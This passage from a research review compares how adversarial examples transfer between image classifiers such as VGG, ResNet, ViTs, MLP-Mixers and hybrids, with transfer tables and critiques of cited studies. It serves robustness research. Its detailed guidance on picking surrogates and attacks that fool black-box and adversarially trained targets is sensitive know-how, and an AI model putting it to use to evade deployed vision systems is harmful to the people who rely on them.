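The VGGs were weakest even on the defended targets, where VGG-16 had been much stronger than ResNet-152 in the figures from Naseer and colleagues. The two comparisons use different attacks, and one of them combines several surrogates. Combining networks might help ResNets more than VGGs, perhaps because the VGGs' gradients are more alike, but these figures don't establish whether that explains the difference.

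A VGG surrogate can also do poorly against another old CNN. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026), FGSM examples made on a VGG lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 90% to about 77%. PGD examples lowered it only to about 83%, although the same attack had cut the VGG's own accuracy from 98% to about 1%. The test used only one surrogate, so another network might have done no better. AlexNet was also the hardest network to fool directly in the study by Su and colleagues.

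Other recent work leaves the question open because it doesn't use VGG as a separate surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses small versions of DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ViT. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compare more than 100 attacks, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as a target or part of an ensemble. Among their seven undefended targets, I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 had their highest success rate, 36.5%, on VGG-16. The model would probably have misclassified some of these images without the attack, since the success rate counts every wrong answer.

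So VGG's advantage does not generally hold against current targets. A single VGG-16 can still be an excellent surrogate, but the choice of attack seems to matter at least as much as the choice between VGG and ResNet.

### Possible reasons for VGG's strength

Su and colleagues suggest that VGG's plain convolutions are the "stem" of all the other networks, apparently meaning a common core and not only the first layers. If so, changes that disrupt VGG's features should disrupt similar features in most CNNs, and adversarial examples made on VGG should lose some of their advantage against vision transformers, which have no such convolutions. The 2025 ensemble results fit this prediction, but VGG examples also transferred less well than ResNet examples to the defended targets, which the explanation does not account for. The 2026 results fit the prediction less well, because VGG-16 came out ahead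 on a mixture of CNNs and transformers.

Naseer and colleagues propose that VGG's early layers discard fragile features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can alter. They build on a suggestion by Engstrom and colleagues that VGG's first layers may be as robust as those of an adversarially trained network. An attack on VGG would then have to change more robust features, which other networks are more likely to use too. If this is right, a ResNet should also become a better surrogate when training makes its features more robust.

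To test this, Naseer and colleagues used an attack that ignores the labels and pushes the activations of one layer as far as possible from their original values. Using it on VGG-16 reduced the average accuracy of the three ordinary Inception networks to 8.4%, about half their accuracy under the input diversity attack. The same kind of attack transferred less well from an ordinary ResNet-50, but adversarial training made the ResNet-50 a better surrogate. Both results fit the explanation. However, adversarial training changes every layer, so the experiment does not show that the early layers are responsible. In VGG, the attack worked best on the third of the five blocks of convolutions. A more direct test would measure how much small perturbations change the early activations of VGG and ResNet, then exchange or retrain only those layers.

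The other explanations concern simpler differences: VGG has no skip connections, its original version has no batch normalization, it has relatively few layers, and it is less accurate than most later networks. AlexNet also lacks skip connections and batch normalization, and it has even fewer layers and lower accuracy (56.9%). Like VGG, it consists of plain convolutions followed by fully connected layers. Yet Su and colleagues found both VGGs significantly stronger than every other surrogate, including AlexNet, and Naseer and colleagues also got better transfer from VGG's features than from AlexNet's. These traits are therefore not enough to make a network as strong a surrogate as VGG.

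Low accuracy is the easiest explanation to rule out as the main one. In the 18-network study, the largest MobileNet (70.9%) and Inception-v1 (69.8%) were about as accurate as VGG-16 (71.5%) and VGG-19 (71.1%), and the smaller MobileNets were far less accurate. If low accuracy made a network a strong surrogate, the MobileNets and Inception-v1 should all have matched or beaten the VGGs as surrogates.

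The effect of depth is harder to judge. AlexNet may have too few layers to learn features that later networks share, and ResNet-152 may have so many that its gradients become more specific to it, which would favor VGG's 16 to 19 layers. However, Inception-v1 was a weaker surrogate than VGG even though it has 22 layers and no skip connections. It also differs from VGG in other ways, such as its parallel convolutions, so depth could still be one factor among several. Comparing depths within a family could help, but in the 18-network study, transfer rates between members of a family were often too close to 100% to differ much. A proper test would train networks of the same design at several depths and compare how well their adversarial examples transfer to the same targets outside the family.

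The evidence on batch normalization is suggestive but mixed. In the table by Wu, Zhu and colleagues in the previous section, VGG-13 with batch normalization was a weak surrogate against the DenseNets. That would make sense if VGG's strength depends on having no batch normalization, but the budget was also much smaller than in the 18-network study, and the VGG had fewer layers. Ravikumar and colleagues' tests between copies of VGG-11 gave opposite results for the two training methods. None of these tables includes two VGGs that differ only in normalization and attack the same targets, but later experiments on normalization make that comparison.

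### Skip connections between and within networks

A lack of skip connections does not by itself make a network a good surrogate, though it could contribute to VGG's strength. Su and colleagues report no advantage over the ResNets for the Inception networks without skip connections, and Inception-v2's examples transferred poorly to VGG.

The Skip Gradient Method, from Wu, Wang and colleagues' work on skip connections, improves a ResNet surrogate by giving more weight to the gradient that returns through its skip connections. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised ResNet-50's success against VGG-16 from 57.9% to 73.2%. This benefit from relying more on skip connections seems at odds with the strength of VGG, which has none.

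Comparing VGG with ResNet involves two networks that differ in weights, normalization, depth and accuracy, whereas the Skip Gradient Method keeps one trained ResNet and its predictions unchanged and changes only how the attack computes the gradient. Its success means that, within that ResNet, the gradient through the skip connections is more useful for transfer than the gradient through the residual modules.

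This does not imply that adding skip connections to VGG would make it a better surrogate. VGG's convolutional layers have to carry all the information from one stage to the next, while the residual modules in a ResNet only add to what the skip connections already carry. The two kinds of layers may therefore learn different features, and their gradients may transfer differently. A ResNet could have its most transferable gradients in its skip connections and still be a weaker surrogate than a network without any. Testing whether skip connections help or hurt would require training the same network with and without them, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and testing both versions on the same targets.

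## Pairwise tests between CNNs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

In 2021 several groups tested how well adversarial examples transfer between CNNs and newer patch-based networks. Examples made on CNNs rarely fooled ViTs, while examples made on ViTs fooled CNNs more often. Most later results agree, but the networks in these tests also differ in training data, image size and accuracy, so the pattern may not be due to architecture.

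### ViTs, BiTs and ResNets

Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between all pairs of eight networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and seven networks on ImageNet. Each transfer rate is the highest achieved by FGSM, PGD or the momentum attack. The perturbation budget was about 8 on the CIFAR sets and 16 on ImageNet, on the 0 to 255 scale. With 1,000 images per pair, chance could shift a rate by about 3 percentage points.

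The main comparison pairs BiT-R50, a 50-layer CNN, with ViT-L/16, a 24-layer vision transformer that uses 16×16 patches. Adversarial examples made on BiT-R50 fooled ViT-L/16 on 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images, 15.5% of CIFAR-100 images and 11.8% of ImageNet images. Examples made on ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-R50 more often, at rates of 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3% respectively.

The table below averages their transfer rates by family. It leaves out a ViT–ResNet hybrid and tests between copies of the same network.

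| Surrogate → target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT → ViT | 73% | 82% | 59% |
| ViT → BiT | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| ViT → ResNet | 16% | 11% | 37% |
| BiT → ViT | 11% | 25% | 10% |
| BiT → BiT | 64% | 65% | 26% |
| BiT → ResNet | 8% | 5% | 18% |
| ResNet → ViT | 7% | 20% | 24% |
| ResNet → BiT | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| ResNet → ResNet | 85% | 72% | 88% |

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that transfer is generally high within a family and low between families. They note an exception on ImageNet, where transfer between the two BiTs was low. The larger BiT was a weak surrogate. It fooled the smaller one on only 28.0% of images, while ResNet-50 did so on more than half and ViT-B/16, a 12-layer ViT, on 40.8%. The smaller BiT fooled the larger on 24.9% of images, but the rates for all surrogates against that target were between 24.4% and 27.4%, so being from the same family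 gave the smaller BiT no advantage.

Image size also had a large effect. On ImageNet, adversarial examples transferred between ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/16 for 224×224 images about 90% of the time in each direction, although ViT-L/16 has twice as many layers. But when Mahmood and colleagues paired that ViT-L/16 with a version for 512×512 images, the rates were 64.5% and 43.4%. The two versions have the same architecture, so the lower rates probably come from resizing the perturbation or from differences in training. The 11.8% and 34.3% in the main example also involve the 512×512 version. With the 224×224 version, the rates are 8.4% and 40.0%, so the asymmetry is larger.

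*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* reports separate results for each attack, which can be used to estimate the affinity within each family. With the momentum attack, the average transfer rate was 90.0% between ViT-B/16 and the smaller-image ViT-L/16, and 88.1% between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. It was 42.0% from these ViTs to the ResNets and 22.7% from the ResNets to the ViTs. The two-by-two calculation gives an affinity of 28 points, compared with 24 for VGG and DenseNet under I-FGSM. With FGSM, the corresponding affinities are 14 and 11 points. The comparison is rough because the tests used different networks, images and iterative attacks, but it suggests that a ViT and a ResNet are only slightly further apart than two families of CNNs can be.

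All three attacks transferred better from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 than in the other direction, but their rates differed. FGSM reached 44.0% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 22.2% in reverse, the momentum attack 43.4% and 23.8%, and PGD 21.0% and 7.3%. The two iterative attacks may have been at a disadvantage, because Mahmood and colleagues ran them for 10 steps in these tests and 20 in their direct attacks. If they kept the same step size, 10 steps would cover only half the perturbation budget.

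More recent results also show that some CNNs are nearly as hard to fool as some transformers. When Wang and colleagues ran I-FGSM on ResNet-50, the examples fooled VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 on more than 33% of images, but Inception-v3 on only 17.7%. They fooled Swin on 15.7% and ViT on 7.5%, again counting images the models would have misclassified without the attack. Wang and colleagues also warn that newer downloadable ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. Two studies of "ResNet-50" may therefore be testing quite different networks.

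### Pre-training and the direction of transfer

On CIFAR-100, adversarial examples transferred better from ResNets to ViTs than from ViTs to ResNets, the reverse of the usual pattern. Examples made on ResNet-56 fooled ViT-B/16 22.2% of the time, while those made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-56 only 9.0% of the time. Examples made on ViTs still fooled the BiT CNNs about twice as often as the reverse. Whether transfer is stronger from transformers to CNNs than from CNNs to transformers therefore depends on which CNNs one tests.

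Adversarial examples from ViTs fooled BiTs about three times as often as they fooled ResNets on CIFAR-10, and five times as often on CIFAR-100. The pre-training that BiTs shared with ViTs could explain this gap. On ImageNet, where all the networks had trained on ImageNet photographs, ViT examples fooled BiTs and ResNets at similar rates. The gap on CIFAR could also come from other differences, because the ResNets used there are much smaller than the BiTs and were designed for small images.

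An experiment in the supplemental material gives more direct evidence about pre-training. The attacker trained a surrogate on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, using the predictions of the target, ViT-L/16, as labels, and then ran the momentum attack on the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Accuracy left on ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, no pre-training | 92.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.4% |
| ViT-B/32, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 53.0% |

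Without pre-training, the ViT was a worse surrogate than VGG-16, even though the target was another ViT. The pre-trained ViT was much better than both. But a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images, very few for training a ViT from scratch, so the ViT without pre-training was probably a poor classifier. Pre-training may have helped by giving the surrogate generally better features, whether or not the target had learned from the same data.

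Shared pre-training data also did not guarantee transfer. On ImageNet, adversarial examples made on BiTs fooled the ViTs less than half as often as those made on ResNets, although only the BiTs had the same pre-training as the ViTs.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, compared a wider range of downloadable networks. They used FGSM for the transfer tests because earlier work had found that one-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. They also found low transfer from CNNs to ViTs and higher transfer between networks of similar structure. Some of their CNNs were pre-trained on 100 million or 940 million images, compared with 14 million for the original ViTs. They concluded that ordinary pre-training on larger datasets did not significantly improve robustness. Pre-training could still affect transfer, since it could make two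 networks' gradients more alike without making either network harder to fool directly.

### MLP-Mixer as a third party

Low transfer from a ResNet to a ViT could mean that the ResNet is a weak surrogate, that the ViT is a hard target, or that adversarial examples transfer poorly between these two architectures in particular. MLP-Mixer can help distinguish these explanations because it works on patches like a ViT but has no attention.

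In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) tested transfer among two ViTs, two Mixers and four ResNets. They ran I-FGSM for seven steps with a perturbation budget of 16, using images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Their success rates include images the target misclassifies without any attack, which make up 9.3% of images for ViT-B/16, 13.8% for Mixer-B/16 and 7.0% for ResNet-50.

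Subtracting these errors gives an estimate of the share of all images that the attack changed from right to wrong. The table gives the published rates, followed by the corrected values in parentheses, in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Target: ViT-B/16 | Target: Mixer-B/16 | Target: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 48.8% (35.0) | 31.7% (24.7) |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9% (24.6) | – | 32.0% (25.0) |
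| ResNet-50 | 17.7% (8.4) | 28.4% (14.6) | – |

The correction makes a big difference for Mixer-B, the least accurate of the three models. In the published figures, adversarial examples transfer almost equally well in both directions between Mixer-B and ResNet-50, but after the correction Mixer-B is clearly the better surrogate. Dividing by the target's clean accuracy, which gives the success rate among images it originally classified correctly, would raise all the corrected rates by 8% to 16% of their value and leave these comparisons much the same. The correction also removes most of the apparent transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/16, because the published rate is 13.6% and the ViT misclassifies 10.7% of the images without any attack.

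After correction, adversarial examples made on Mixer-B fool ViT-B and ResNet-50 about equally often, so ViT-B does not look like an especially hard target. ResNet-50 looks like a weak surrogate, because examples made on it fool Mixer-B much less often than examples made on ViT-B do (14.6 points against 35.0). This suggests that CNN examples transfer poorly to ViTs mainly because the CNN is a weak surrogate.

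But the similar designs of ViT-B and Mixer-B could also produce these numbers. Suppose their shared features, such as 16×16 patches and layer normalization, add 16 points to transfer in each direction. Without those features, Mixer-B would fool ViT-B about as often as ResNet-50 does, and ViT-B would be a hard target.

The six rates cannot distinguish between these two explanations. If ViT-B and Mixer-B have an affinity of $w$ in both directions, one can get the same rates without any affinity by making three changes:

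- Raise the source strength and target weakness of ViT-B by $w/2$ each.
- Do the same for Mixer-B.
- Lower both values for ResNet-50 by $w/2$.

The changes add $w$ to transfer between ViT-B and Mixer-B and cancel out for every pair that includes ResNet-50. With three networks, the one remaining degree of freedom can therefore reveal only affinity that differs between the two directions. There is little of that here, since the corrected rates from ViT-B to Mixer-B, Mixer-B to ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 to ViT-B total 68.4 points and the three reverse rates total 63.9. Detecting affinity that is the same in both directions would require at least four networks, including more than one kind of CNN to separate a weakness of ResNets from a weakness of CNNs.

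Benz and colleagues' direct attacks offer some evidence of an affinity between Mixer-B and ViT-B. PGD with a budget of 0.3 fooled ResNet-50 on 86.3% of images but ViT-B on only 63.6%, counting images misclassified without an attack. The C&W attack needed a change about 26% larger in Euclidean length for ViT-B than for ResNet-50. To a first-order approximation, if Mixer-B's gradients were equally aligned with both networks, its examples should fool ViT-B less often. They fooled both about equally, which suggests that Mixer-B's gradients are better aligned with ViT-B. However, the transfer attack used a budget more than 50 times that of the PGD test, and the approximation may be poor at that size.

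Pre-training does not easily explain the Mixer results. Benz and colleagues list the Mixers and the standard ResNet-50 as trained on ImageNet alone, but adversarial examples made on Mixer-B fooled ResNet-50 more often than the reverse. They also tested a ResNet-50 pre-trained on a much larger collection of images with hashtags. Examples made on this model had a corrected fooling rate of 6.0 percentage points on ViT-B, slightly below the standard ResNet-50's 8.4. This model and the ViT were pre-trained on different images, so the comparison does not test the effect of shared data. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out all other factors is nearly impossible when using published models.

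*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a similar pattern with newer attacks. Adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 and Swin fooled MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, another MLP model, more often than examples made on CNNs did. Under every attack tested, Inception-v3 examples fooled ViT-B/16 much less often than ViT-B/16 examples fooled Inception-v3. These results strengthen the evidence for the pattern, but either source strength or affinity could explain them.

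### Are transformers good surrogates?

Even if ViTs fool CNNs more often than CNNs fool ViTs, an attacker targeting a CNN may still do better with a CNN surrogate. Choosing a surrogate requires comparing different surrogates against the same target. In the ImageNet tests by Mahmood and colleagues, ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-50 on 89.4% of images, while ViT-B/16 fooled it on 44.0%. Against the smaller BiT, the two ResNets reached 54% to 55% and the three ViTs 34% to 41%. In Benz and colleagues' results, ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-50 on 81.6% of images, compared with 31.7% for ViT-B. The ResNets have an advantage against such similar targets, but a CNN is still the better surrogate in these cases.

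*Defense That Attacks* uses a small ViT and three small CNNs as surrogates against a more varied set of targets. The attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over darker copies of the image, with a budget of 16. The table gives the targets' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more transfer. All surrogates and targets had standard training in the first two columns and adversarial training in the last two.

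| Surrogate | Standard: seven CNNs | Standard: ViT-B/16 | Adversarial training: seven CNNs | Adversarial training: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77.5% | 83.8% | 63.8% | 68.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.0% | 53.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 19.8% | 43.9% | 7.2% | 16.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 37.1% | 60.4% | 10.1% | 19.6% |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 41.1% | 33.9% | 23.8% | 6.9% |

ViT-Tiny was the weakest surrogate against the CNNs and the strongest against ViT-B/16, with either kind of training. Some CNN targets were larger versions of the CNN surrogates, but ViT-Tiny still ranked last on the ResNet and NASNet targets alone, which were not closely related to any surrogate. The paper's text gives 11.95% instead of 6.9% for adversarially trained ViTs attacking each other, which would not change the ranking.

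This is better evidence than the Mixer results that adversarial examples transfer especially well between ViTs, because a surrogate that was strong in general would have done well against the CNNs too. Pre-training is also less of a problem with the adversarially trained networks, since they were all trained for the study with the same adversarial method. However, the CNNs and ViTs were trained with different optimizers and schedules, which could still account for some of the difference. The study did not test any pair in both directions, so its results provide no evidence about the asymmetry.

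Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, reach the opposite conclusion and recommend transformers as surrogates. They took six networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which has larger images in ten classes. They ran 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 4 on the images that all six networks classified correctly, between 4,542 and 7,517 per dataset.

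On CIFAR-100, the one ViT had the highest surrogate score, 0.88, compared with an average of 0.59 for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. It was also the hardest target to fool, with a target score of 0.30 against 0.96 for the ResNets (higher means easier to fool). DeiT, Swin and ConViT (a transformer with a built-in tendency to act like a CNN) fell in between on average. The same trend appeared on CIFAR-10 but was much weaker on STL-10.

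Li and colleagues' scoring method favours the ViT as a surrogate. Each network's score covers the other five networks as targets, so the ViT's score leaves out the hardest target, the ViT itself, and includes both of the easily fooled ResNets. Each ResNet's score includes the ViT and only one other ResNet. If the scores were simple averages, this alone would give the ViT an advantage of $(0.96 - 0.30)/5 \approx 0.13$, nearly half of its lead. Li and colleagues instead use the Euclidean length of the list of rates, which also rewards uneven results, so a surrogate with rates of 90% and 10% scores higher than one with two rates of 50%.

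Neither problem necessarily explains the whole lead, but the evidence for transformers as a family still comes from a single ViT. Li and colleagues also classify DeiT as a hybrid, although it differs from ViT mainly in how it is trained.

Training only the final layer may also have made these networks unusually easy to fool. Li and colleagues chose a budget of 4 because many transfer rates reached 100% at a budget of 8. With a budget also close to 8, Mahmood and colleagues found that most rates between families on CIFAR-10 were below 30% in networks without frozen ImageNet features. The ViT's lead in attacks on networks with frozen features may therefore not extend to image classifiers in general.

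Shao and colleagues found that examples made on ViTs could be stronger than those made on CNNs at large budgets, so rankings in other tests may also depend on the budget.

Weak transfer from a ViT could also be due to the attack. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) examines whether large ViTs have weak features or whether ordinary attacks use them poorly. Changing the attack can greatly improve transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports an average success rate of 84.3% from ViT-B to six CNNs, up from about 51% with the momentum attack alone. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) also improves transfer with an attack designed for ViTs.

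For comparison, Wang and colleagues' momentum attack on ResNet-50 averaged about 50% against VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The two studies used different targets, so they do not show which surrogate is better, but they give no sign that a plain attack works especially well on a ViT.

Wang and colleagues improved transfer from CNNs to transformers by running the momentum attack on four CNNs together instead of ResNet-50 alone. The success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% against ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% against Swin. Since this gain required no attention layers, the weak transfer from ResNet-50 was partly specific to that network.

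The asymmetry between ViTs and CNNs also appears with attacks that do not use gradients. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used RayS and Square Attack, which build an adversarial example by trying changes and observing the surrogate's outputs. Examples made on ViTs still fooled CNNs much more often than the reverse, so poor gradients from CNN surrogates cannot fully explain the asymmetry. One possibility raised in the study is that these attacks mainly disturb local features, to which ViTs are less sensitive. Another is that ViTs are harder to fool, so the attacks make larger changes on them, as DeepFool did on VGG-11. Comparing the size of the changes made on each surrogate would help to distinguish these explanations.

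## Statistical studies across many architectures, including hybrids and modernized CNNs

A ViT and a ResNet differ in nearly every component, so tests between them cannot show which differences affect transfer. Networks that mix the two designs, such as ConvNeXt, hybrids and patch-based MLP models, can help identify them. In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues measured transfer among 69 ImageNet networks, including many of these mixed designs, and looked for the components that best predicted it.

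### A similarity score for 69 networks

Their score, similarity by attack transferability (SAT), combines the transfer rates in both directions:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbf{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}$$

Here $x_A$ is the adversarial example made on network $A$, and $X_{AB}$ is the set of images that both networks classify correctly without an attack. The score is the logarithm of the average of the two transfer rates, in percent. It can be at most $\log 100 \approx 4.61$, and the small constant $\varepsilon_s$ keeps it finite when no adversarial examples transfer.

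Hwang and colleagues chose networks from a public library with an accuracy between 79% and 83%, so accuracy should explain little of the variation. They excluded networks trained with extra data or distillation from another network, and those with unusual image sizes. They ran PGD for 50 steps with a budget of 8 on 5,000 images. With samples of that size, the average rate between ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

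The scores also depended little on the attack. For eight of the networks, scores from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, had a correlation of 0.98 with those from PGD. This seems at odds with the way surrogate rankings changed between attacks in earlier tests, but SAT averages over the two directions, which could hide such changes. In terms of the three-part split, the average is

$$\tfrac12(t_{A,B}+t_{B,A})=\mu+\tfrac12(u_A+v_A)+\tfrac12(u_B+v_B)+\tfrac12(w_{A,B}+w_{B,A})$$

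The score therefore hides any difference in transfer between the two directions. It also reflects more than how similar two networks are, because a network that is both a strong surrogate and an easy target will appear similar to every other network.

Averaging the two directions may hide a large asymmetry. Hwang and colleagues also tried a score that uses only one direction, which needs less computation, and found that its correlation with the full score was 0.82. If one ignores the logarithm and assumes that the two directions vary equally, the correlation between a single direction and the average is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two directions. This makes $\rho$ only about 0.34, so the transfer rate in one direction would be a poor guide to the rate in the other.

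### Components that predict similarity

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, including its base architecture (CNN, transformer, MLP, hybrid or found by automated search), stem, input resolution, normalization and activation. For every pair of networks, they recorded which components differed and used those differences to predict the score with gradient-boosting regression, which adds up many decision trees. They then used permutation importance, shuffling one component at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed.

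The base architecture mattered most. The stem and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalization, activation and the presence of attention layers. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately and is one of ConvNeXt's main features, mattered little.

These importances don't show the effect of changing a single component, because the components tend to occur together. All ten networks listed as transformers use layer normalization and GELU. Of the 39 listed as CNNs, only ConvNeXt-T uses layer normalization as its only type of normalization, and only three use GELU as their only activation function. The regression therefore has very few cases that could separate the effect of being a transformer from the effect of these two components. When two components carry nearly the same information, shuffling one may change the predictions little, even if both matter.

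The labels are also rough. PiT, a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens between stages as a CNN shrinks its feature maps, is labeled a transformer in its smaller size and a hybrid in its larger one. The regression includes only whether two networks differ in a component, so it cannot account for a network whose adversarial examples transfer well or badly to every other network. Hwang and colleagues do not report how well it predicts transfer between pairs left out of the fitting.

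Input resolution may appear important partly because of how transfer was tested. When two networks took images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resized the adversarial example, and Su and colleagues had found that resizing greatly weakens such examples. Eighteen of the 69 networks take 256×256 images, and most of the rest take 224×224. Transfer between two 256×256 networks therefore avoids the resizing needed between either of them and most of the other networks, regardless of how similarly the two respond to images.

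### Where the mixed designs fall

Hwang and colleagues also sorted the networks into ten clusters by their SAT scores. The method accounts for each network's total similarity to the others, which partly corrects for networks that transfer well to everything. The table shows the clusters that contain mixed designs, numbered as in the paper.

| Cluster | Members | Stem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ViT-S/16, ConViT-B, CrossViT-B, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S | 16×16 patches |
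| 2 | Swin-T and a variant of it, two Twins, NesT-T, CoaT-Lite, ConvNeXt-T, ResMLP-B24 | 4×4 patches (8×8 in ResMLP-B24) |
| 3 | PiT-S, PiT-B, Visformer-S, TNT-S, two XCiTs, HaloRegNetZ | overlapping patches or convolutions |
| 4 and 5 | nine CNNs with self-attention, three without | stacks of 3×3 convolutions |
| 8 | ConvMixer, PoolFormer, two NFNets, two ResNet relatives | mixed |
| 9 | ViT-B/32, R26+ViT-S, five CNNs | mixed |

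The first two clusters closely follow patch size. Cluster 1 consists of exactly the seven networks that cut the image into 16×16 patches, including two MLP models without attention, ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S. Cluster 2 contains all seven networks with 4×4 patches, including ConvNeXt-T, which also has no attention, Swin, and Twins, a transformer that combines attention within small regions and across the whole image.

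The two versions of ResMLP mix tokens in the same way, but ResMLP-B24 uses 8×8 patches and falls in cluster 2, away from ResMLP-S24. It is also a larger model, so patch size may not be the only reason. ViT-B/32 uses 32×32 patches and falls in cluster 9, away from ViT-S/16 and the DeiTs. R26+ViT-S, also in cluster 9, runs a small ResNet before the transformer and likewise has one token for each 32×32 region.

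Attention alone does not bring a CNN close to the transformers. Nine of the networks listed as CNNs replace some of their convolutions with self-attention, and all nine fall in clusters 4 and 5, along with three CNNs that have similar stems but no self-attention. However, all 12 networks in these clusters take 256×256 images, so resizing may have helped group them. The only similar network that takes 224×224 images, HaloRegNetZ, falls in cluster 3 with the transformers and hybrids.

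A transformer-like layout is also not enough by itself to place a network in clusters 1 and 2. ConvMixer cuts the image into 7×7 patches and processes them with convolutions, and PoolFormer replaces a transformer's attention with simple averaging. Both fall in cluster 8 with NFNet-L0, a CNN without normalization layers. ConvMixer uses batch normalization, unlike every network in clusters 1 and 2, and this could explain why it falls outside them.

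The clusters suggest that patch size and general layout predict a network's similarity to others better than whether it has attention. However, networks that share a stem may also share a training recipe, and the study did not test whether changing the stem of a trained design would move it to another cluster.

In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) suggest why stems could matter. They compared the early features of a CNN and a ViT on distorted copies of the same images, and found that both networks often responded to the same object parts and edges. They argue that early responses depend on what each patch or filter window contains and on how these pieces are arranged. If so, two networks that divide the image along the same grid may be sensitive to similar pixel changes. However, they compared the feature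 maps by eye, and they do not claim that early responses directly cause transfer.

### Changing only the training recipe

Hwang and colleagues also compared networks that shared an architecture but differed in training. The table gives the average scores, with each average converted back to a percentage transfer rate in parentheses. The ordinary average of the transfer rates would be somewhat higher.

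| What differs | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training recipe | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average over all pairs of the 69 architectures was lower still, at 2.73 (15%). Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture creates more diversity than training does. But, as they acknowledge, networks with different architectures usually differ in training too, so the 2.73 reflects both. ResNet-50's score was 0.96 lower with a new training recipe than with new random weights, and the average for different architectures was only another 0.54 lower. For ViT-S, the two differences were 0.77 and 0.71. By this comparison, the recipe matters at least as much as the architecture.

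That reading may overstate the effect of the recipe, because the recipes in this test varied more than those of the 69 networks. The 22 ResNet-50s included two trained on a billion additional images, and the seven ViT-S models included three trained without labels. At least one ResNet-50 also had a different stem, so the architecture was not entirely fixed. Separating the effects of architecture and recipe would require training several architectures with each of several recipes.

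Adversarial training can outweigh architecture. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tests ConvNeXt-L on adversarial examples made jointly on five networks, including ConvNeXt-T, with a perturbation budget of 16. One of its baseline attacks fooled the normally trained ConvNeXt-L on 85.8% of images and an adversarially trained one on 14.9%. Replacing the adversarially trained network's patch stem with convolutions left the rate almost unchanged at 14.6%. Because the five surrogates had different kinds of stems, this comparison shows how easy the target is to fool in general, and transfer could still be higher between networks with the same stem.

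*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial examples could transfer poorly between a robust and an ordinary network of the same architecture, but better between robust networks of different architectures. It therefore calls the idea that architectural similarity explains transfer "highly conditional".

### Hybrids as surrogates and targets

Tables that report each direction separately can show details that SAT leaves out. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested four CNNs, two transformers that process the image in stages (PiT and Swin), a standard ViT, and Visformer, a hybrid with convolutions in its early layers and attention in later ones. They used 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly, 10 attack steps and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives their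 results for the attack that combines momentum with input diversity.

| Surrogate | Other CNNs (average) | ViT-B | PiT-B | Visformer-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.7% | 30.4% | 37.4% | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 63.4% | 30.2% | 40.9% | 48.0% | 48.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 60.0% | 26.0% | 35.2% | 45.7% | 44.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 76.5% | 34.0% | 43.6% | 60.6% | 57.2% |
| ViT-B | 53.5% | – | 54.0% | 55.0% | 61.7% |
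| PiT-B | 56.7% | 47.9% | – | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| Visformer-S | 69.3% | 53.4% | 71.0% | – | 76.9% |
| Swin-T | 61.6% | 48.7% | 65.3% | 69.3% | – |

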